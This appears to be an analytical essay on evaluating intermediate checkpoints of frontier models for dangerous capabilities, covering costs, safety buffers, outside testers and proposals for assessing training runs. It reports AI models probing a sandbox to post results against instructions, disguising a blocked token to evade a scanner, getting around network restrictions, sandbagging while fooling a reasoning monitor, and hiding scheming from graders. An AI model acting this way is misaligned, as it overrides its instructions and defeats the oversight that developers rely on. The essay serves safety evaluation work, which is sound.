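Since Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic has tested several checkpoints, or "snapshots", of its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 says that some checkpoints had full safety training and others were helpful-only. Testers generally ran every test on every checkpoint, with and without extended thinking where possible.

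Some checkpoints did better on tests related to weapons and others on hacking or autonomous work, so Anthropic pooled the scores of all the checkpoints when deciding on safeguards. It released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It published mainly the final models' results, so readers can't see how much the checkpoints differed.

Taking the best score from several checkpoints is cautious, but luck inflates the result. If five checkpoints have the same true ability and each score has a standard error of 4 points, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. That's acceptable when the aim is to avoid underestimating a model, but it would be misleading in a comparison with an older model tested only once.

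Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a small group of partners in April 2026. It reported the highest score from any checkpoint on automated tests of skills related to biological weapons. Expert red-teaming and trials with human participants take much longer, so the company ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier checkpoint. It then compared automated scores to check that this version was about as capable as the released model.

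In one of these trials, 12 PhD-level biologists used the checkpoint to help write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Their protocols contained an average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. If the finished model were modestly better than the checkpoint, the average would probably still have been above that threshold.

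This is a practical way to fit a slow test into a training schedule, but it works only if the quick tests still show differences between the versions. Mythos Preview scored 0.94 on one of the automated virology tasks, and Anthropic says the model has reached the top of many of its objectively scored tests. Two versions that both score close to the maximum can still differ on a harder task.

Anthropic also admitted that it found oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model. Its results show how much the scaffold matters even for a finished model. On a task that involved speeding up a program, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup with the standard scaffold. Testers who used the experimental scaffold only with Opus 4.6, the older model, could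 have concluded that it was more capable than Mythos Preview.

Helpful-only versions remain part of the company's testing. Anthropic used one to measure how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign.

### Checkpoints given to outside testers

Outside testers often receive an earlier checkpoint than the public gets, because they have to start before the model is finished. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's o1 in 2024, but did not test the released model or o1-pro. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes similarly describe testing "a version of" o1 before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

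After about ten days testing the o1-series models it was given, METR could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities. A few changes to the scaffold had substantially improved their performance, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

In February 2025, METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release, along with some of OpenAI's benchmark results. METR found that the checkpoint performed between GPT-4o and o1, which was consistent with OpenAI's findings. Because that range is wide, the agreement is weak evidence that the checkpoint was as capable as the finished model.

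Testers found that an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. No other frontier model had done this. The checkpoint failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial system, but its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit. This failure is therefore weak evidence of what the checkpoint could do with more tokens, and even weaker evidence of what the finished model can do.

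An early checkpoint can also behave worse than the finished model. Outside testers found highly concerning behaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic attributed this largely to the checkpoint's willingness to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, but it had no results from the same tests for the final model, according to a passage quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*. Anthropic also disclosed that early versions occasionally agreed to help plan terrorist attacks, a problem it says later training largely resolved.

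### Failures that appeared only in internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. After OpenAI gave some staff access, the model failed in ways the company's tests had not caught.

In one case, staff asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The public instructions for the task said to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), found one and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up. In another case, a security scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The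 model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it ran its program.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were minor. OpenAI then restored limited access.

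These were mainly failures of behaviour, but the first also showed that the model could find the flaw in its sandbox. A 30-minute test would not have revealed this ability. A checkpoint that has not yet learned to keep working for an hour would be unlikely to show it either, even with the same knowledge of computer security.

Before giving staff the first early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour review for the first time. A team ran about a dozen quick assessments, including checks for sandbagging and a replay of a week of real coding requests. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic concluded that the review had not tested long agent tasks enough, and that many of the worst behaviours were too rare to show up in a small sample.

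During training, Mythos Preview got around network restrictions in about 0.01% of episodes. At that rate, 1,000 test sessions have only about a 10% chance of including a case, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 sessions. Anthropic found these cases by using automated tools to review several hundred thousand transcripts from training. Reinforcement learning produces such transcripts anyway, so a developer can use them to look for dangerous abilities without running a separate test.

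### Missing comparisons

The table shows what each developer or tester disclosed about the early version, and whether anyone can compare it with the finished one.

| Model and tester | Early version | Preparation | Early result | Comparison with the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, OpenAI | unidentified version in development | not described | Critical level not ruled out | Critical level confirmed; no early scores |
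| Astra, SecureBio | pre-release checkpoint | production safeguard classifiers off | 57.8% in virology | about 60%, within the margin of error |
| Claude Opus 4, Anthropic | several checkpoints | with safety training and helpful-only | strengths varied by subject | mainly final scores published |
| Mythos Preview, Anthropic's trial | earlier checkpoint | helpful-only, with research tools | 4.3 critical errors | trial not repeated; automated scores comparable |
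| o1, METR | earlier checkpoint | some work on the scaffold in the o1 series | no confident upper limit for the series | released model not tested |
| Long-running model, OpenAI | version in limited internal use | usual tests before internal use | tests missed serious failures | safeguards improved; no ability scores |

None of these cases includes a dangerous-capability score for a base checkpoint, where the shortfall should be largest. METR's experiment with GPT-4 is more informative about that stage, although it was not run during training and included very little hacking.

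The published cases are also selective. A developer has reason to announce a test that led it to act, as OpenAI did with Astra. If a checkpoint scores low and the finished model turns out to be dangerous, the developer may never retest the checkpoint, and may not have to publish the result if it does. The reports therefore can't show how often early tests miss dangerous abilities.

Deliberate underperformance could make that harder to find out. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it got wrong on purpose. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it underperforms by choice. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did, and a developer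 comparing two checkpoints would have the same problem.

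## The cost of testing checkpoints and the case for and against it

Testing a checkpoint properly takes chips, expert time and sometimes a pause in training. Some people would rather save the chips and time for the finished model. Fine-tuning takes little compute, so their case depends mostly on what else testing requires and on how much an early test can reveal.

### Compute

Suppose a developer tests after every fourfold increase in compute, and each time spends 1% of the compute used so far on fine-tuning a copy. If the last test comes at the very end of the run, it costs 1% of the final total. The test before it came when the run had used a quarter as much, so it cost 0.25%, and the one before that cost about 0.06%. Together they cost at most

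1% × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 1% × 4/3 ≈ 1.3%

Testing at every doubling instead takes at most 1% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2% of the run's final compute, and usually less. If the developer's last tested model used a tenth as much compute as the new one, the fourfold rule requires only one test during the run, when it has used 40% of its final compute. Fine-tuning for that test takes 0.4% of the final compute.

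Even 1% of the pre-training compute is more than light fine-tuning needs. Training on a token takes about as much compute in fine-tuning as in pre-training, so 1% of the compute for Microsoft AI's 30-trillion-token run would be enough to fine-tune on 300 billion tokens. A practice set of 100,000 transcripts, each 10,000 tokens long, has 1 billion tokens.

Full post-training costs far more, and it costs as much on an early checkpoint as on a late one, because the cost depends on the size of the model and the length of the post-training. At the ratio Epoch AI estimated for DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning on one extra checkpoint would cost about 20% as much as pre-training.

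The developer also has to pay to run the tests. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that PaperBench, in which an AI agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per agent, and that running it eight times for a more reliable score costs over $75,000. Ten tests of that size, each run eight times, would cost about $760,000 per checkpoint. That is 0.8% of the cost of training a $100 million model, and twice the cost of the fine-tuning in the example above. A developer running its own model would pay less than these public prices.

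Cheap tests can screen out weak checkpoints. According to Hugging Face, one method estimates a model's score on MMLU to within about 2% from 100 of its 14,000 questions. Agent tests are harder to shorten, and researchers have cut their cost only by a factor of 2 to 3.5 without changing how models rank. Agent tests may also need to be longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* that tests with modest limits on an agent's compute understate its ability at hacking tasks.

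### Staff, delays and false alarms

In 2023, Anthropic expected world-class experts to need at least "many dozens of hours" per topic to look for ways to misuse a model before release. If they needed 60 hours for each of four topics, testing three checkpoints would take 720 hours, or 18 weeks of one expert's full-time work. At $300 an hour, that would cost only $216,000. But few people have the expertise, and testing checkpoints leaves them less time to test the finished model. Anthropic gave a similar reason for testing every six months instead of every three.

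Building and repairing the tests also takes time. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to find its worst-case abilities, it asked outside reviewers only for improvements that it could make within 14 business days. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. One led OpenAI to correct ProtocolQA, a biology test that had overestimated models' abilities, and to rerun every model on the new version. A developer can reuse a corrected test on later checkpoints and on the finished model, so some of the work on an early test is not extra work.

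Outside testers usually get less time than this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers had a single week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU Code of Practice lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They write that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests. But a longer assessment may delay the release, and if the developer keeps training the model in the meantime, the version tested may differ too much from the one released.

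Testing a copy of the model doesn't delay training unless the developer chooses to pause the run. If a $100 million run lasts 100 days, a ten-day pause with idle chips costs $10 million, more than seven times the maximum cost of fine-tuning at every fourfold step. The developer can reduce this loss by using the chips for other work.

False alarms can cost even more. Suppose a false alarm stops training for 30 days in one run out of five. The expected cost is then $6 million per run, more than four times the cost of the fine-tuning. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of falling behind competitors, but they show why a developer might worry more about a wide buffer than about the price of a test. Anthropic promised in 2023 to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause.

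### The risk of keeping copies without refusals

A checkpoint fine-tuned to comply with every request and use hacking tools is dangerous to keep. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious tester could use a helpful-only model in a cyberattack, and that leaked fine-tuning data or methods for bypassing safeguards could help other attackers. They suggest keeping the weights on the developer's servers, giving testers temporary accounts and recording what they do, all of which also takes staff time.

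The danger a fine-tuned copy adds depends on what the developer taught it. A thief with the base checkpoint could easily repeat light fine-tuning on harmless tasks, so a copy trained this way adds little danger. But a copy trained on expert demonstrations of dangerous work may have abilities that the thief could not reproduce. The developer should delete such copies after the test or protect them as carefully as a finished model with the same abilities.

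### The argument for testing only the finished model

Someone who wants to avoid these costs could argue as follows:

1. A model can do serious harm only after its developer deploys it.
2. Post-training preserves and strengthens a checkpoint's dangerous abilities, so a test of the finished model will find anything an earlier test would have found.
3. Testers have limited time and learn most from the strongest version.
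4. Therefore, developers should test only the finished model.

The claim about deployment is mostly right for misuse by customers, but it doesn't account for theft or internal use. METR notes that society requires researchers who study dangerous pathogens to have strong security long before anyone uses their results. OpenAI's 2023 framework also treated having a model and releasing it as different risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* explains that the company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, but could continue developing one rated "high".

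The risk of theft during training is a reason to test before the model is finished. A spy with lasting access to the company's systems may prefer to wait for the finished model, which is stronger and needs no further training, but a thief with only one opportunity will take whatever is there. The developer also needs time to improve its security. Anthropic's recent delay for security and alignment work was at least six weeks, and if a developer learns of the danger only when the model is finished, the weights may be poorly protected for that long.

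### The debate over testing base models

The online exchange *Run evals on base models too* was about whether post-training preserves dangerous abilities. The opening post objected that Google DeepMind was testing models only after training them with human or AI feedback, which might teach a model not to show an ability it still has. In the post's example, a chess program is rewarded for making its trainer work hard to win and penalized for ever beating the trainer. The program would lose its games despite having learned a great deal about chess.

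One participant replied that developers want their models to be good at programming and at acting as agents, so post-training improves these abilities. The participant was more concerned about topics such as biological weapons, where a model may learn to refuse or not try hard, but expected a little fine-tuning to fix this. Because base models would probably do badly on large, open-ended tasks even with good prompts, the participant recommended testing a version trained to perform as well as possible, without safety restrictions. The post's author agreed that such a version might score much higher than the base model, but was "a bit worried about even training that model".

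In METR's experiment with GPT-4, the base model did far worse than the post-trained version, which supports the reply. Testing a base model without fine-tuning would therefore be a poor way to find abilities that the finished model hides.

The exchange also produced a better argument for testing in the format of the pre-training data. Written records of chess games mostly use a standard notation, so a model may play better when it continues such a record than when a user asks it for a move. Testers can try this with little effort, but it is more likely to help with short tasks that resemble existing documents than with breaking into a network, where the model has to respond to what it finds.

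So the claim about post-training is mostly true, as long as the finished version being tested doesn't refuse. That condition often fails because, as Bowen and colleagues found, companies rarely test models both with and without safeguards. There are also exceptions, such as the mathematics problems that only earlier checkpoints solved. Even if testing the finished model always revealed the ability, the result could come too late to prevent a theft.

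### Which version is the strongest

The argument about testers' time assumes that the finished model is the strongest version. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2020 to 2024, disputes this in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He argues that companies underestimate the risk because they don't test versions specially trained for a dangerous task, such as designing a new biological weapon. He wrote that only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and that public reports contained limited evidence that it was doing them. OpenAI later ran such a test on gpt-oss, although it was about to release that model's weights.

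A reader objected that a model's most capable version doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep building better scaffolds. Adler generally agreed, but replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions for internal use and don't seem to test those either. Adler's point is strong because testing an existing version requires no new training.

Adler's proposal would make checkpoint tests slightly more expensive. Fine-tuning separately for biology, chemistry, hacking and autonomous work at every fourfold increase in training compute would use at most 5.3% of the final compute, up from 1.3% without separate fine-tuning. The larger expense is finding good demonstrations and experts in each field. In a separate comment, Adler said that some companies run a few safety tests automatically during training and fuller sets on late checkpoints, but he considered this insufficient. He also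 suggested that task-specific fine-tuning might reduce sandbagging.

Testing only the finished model also leaves the developer fewer ways to act on the result. By then it can no longer pause the run, has paid for all of it and may have announced a release date. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of Astra, so it was able to restrict internal work on the model before finishing it. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, recommended in Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4* that developers scale models up in fairly small steps and run checks at each one, rather than increasing training compute a hundredfold at once.

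In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, argued that the safety community should stop pursuing pre-deployment evaluations and voluntary commitments, and work more on expert oversight and AI governance. If he is right, the case for both early and late tests is weaker. But a developer still needs some way to measure a model's abilities to decide when it needs stronger security.

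### Outside assessment of training runs

An early checkpoint may also reveal behaviour that the finished model has learned to hide. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes this argument about scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Early in reinforcement learning, a model might openly reason about how to fool its graders. With more training, it might keep reasoning this way without writing it down, or the developer might train it to write more innocent-looking reasoning. A test of the finished model could then miss the scheming.

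Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, proposes three kinds of outside assessment. In checkpoint evaluations, outsiders test intermediate versions of the model or send tests for the developer to run. In data inspections, they examine the training examples, the practice tasks and the model's attempts at those tasks. In process reviews, they study how the developer responded to warning signs, for example whether it repaired a faulty task or only trained the model to stop showing the problem.

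The main drawback is the risk of leaking trade secrets. A developer can prevent bulk copying of training data by keeping the data on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. But an assessor can remember a short description of a new algorithm, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect it. Apollo Research suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints.

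According to the proposal, the assessment wouldn't delay releases because it can run alongside training, while tests of a nearly finished model hold up the launch. This is plausible if the assessors find nothing, but a worrying result could still stop the run, and someone at the company has to answer the assessors' questions. The benefit is also uncertain. Nobody has yet seen a model develop lasting, hidden goals in ordinary training, so assessors can't check whether their methods would detect such goals. The proposal therefore supports keeping checkpoints and training records more strongly than it supports any particular test of them.

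### Three policies compared

Suppose pre-training a new model costs $100 million, and the developer's last tested model used a tenth as much compute. Under the fourfold rule, the developer would test one checkpoint, 40% of the way through pre-training. The table compares skipping that test, fine-tuning the checkpoint lightly with a wide buffer, and giving it full post-training at the DeepSeek-R1 ratio. It leaves out the cost of running the tests.

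| Policy | Added training cost | Other costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip early tests | none | rushed security work or a delayed release if the finished model is dangerous | any danger that arises before the final test |
| Test lightly with a wide buffer | $0.4 million | expert time; more false alarms | skills from long reinforcement learning, unless the buffer covers them |
| Give the checkpoint full post-training | about $20 million | weeks of work; a dangerous copy to protect | gains from the remaining pre-training and from later methods |

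Skipping the test is reasonable when the model is far below any threshold. Suppose the last finished model was 100 times below the nearest threshold in effective compute. If the new model has 10 times as much compute and post-training worth another factor of 3, it will still be about three times below. If the last model was only 20 times below, the same growth would take the new one past the threshold.

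Full post-training allows a narrower buffer, but the buffer must also cover the compute that the main run uses during post-training and testing. On Olmo 3's schedule, the checkpoint would be ready on about day 19. Nine days of post-training and a week of tests would end on day 35, by which time the main run would have used 1.8 times as much compute as it had by day 19. Even if the test missed nothing, the buffer would have to be 4 × 1.8, or about 7, compared with 30 for light fine-tuning that misses a factor of 5. At Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth a year, the narrower buffer would set off the alarm about 7 months before the threshold instead of about 11.

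Those four months are probably not worth $20 million for every checkpoint. But after a light test has set off the trigger, spending the same amount on full post-training could show whether a month-long pause, which would cost $30 million in idle chips, is necessary. A developer could therefore run light tests routinely and do full post-training only when one sets off the trigger. The post-trained copy might be above the capability threshold, so the developer would need the stronger security in place before making it.
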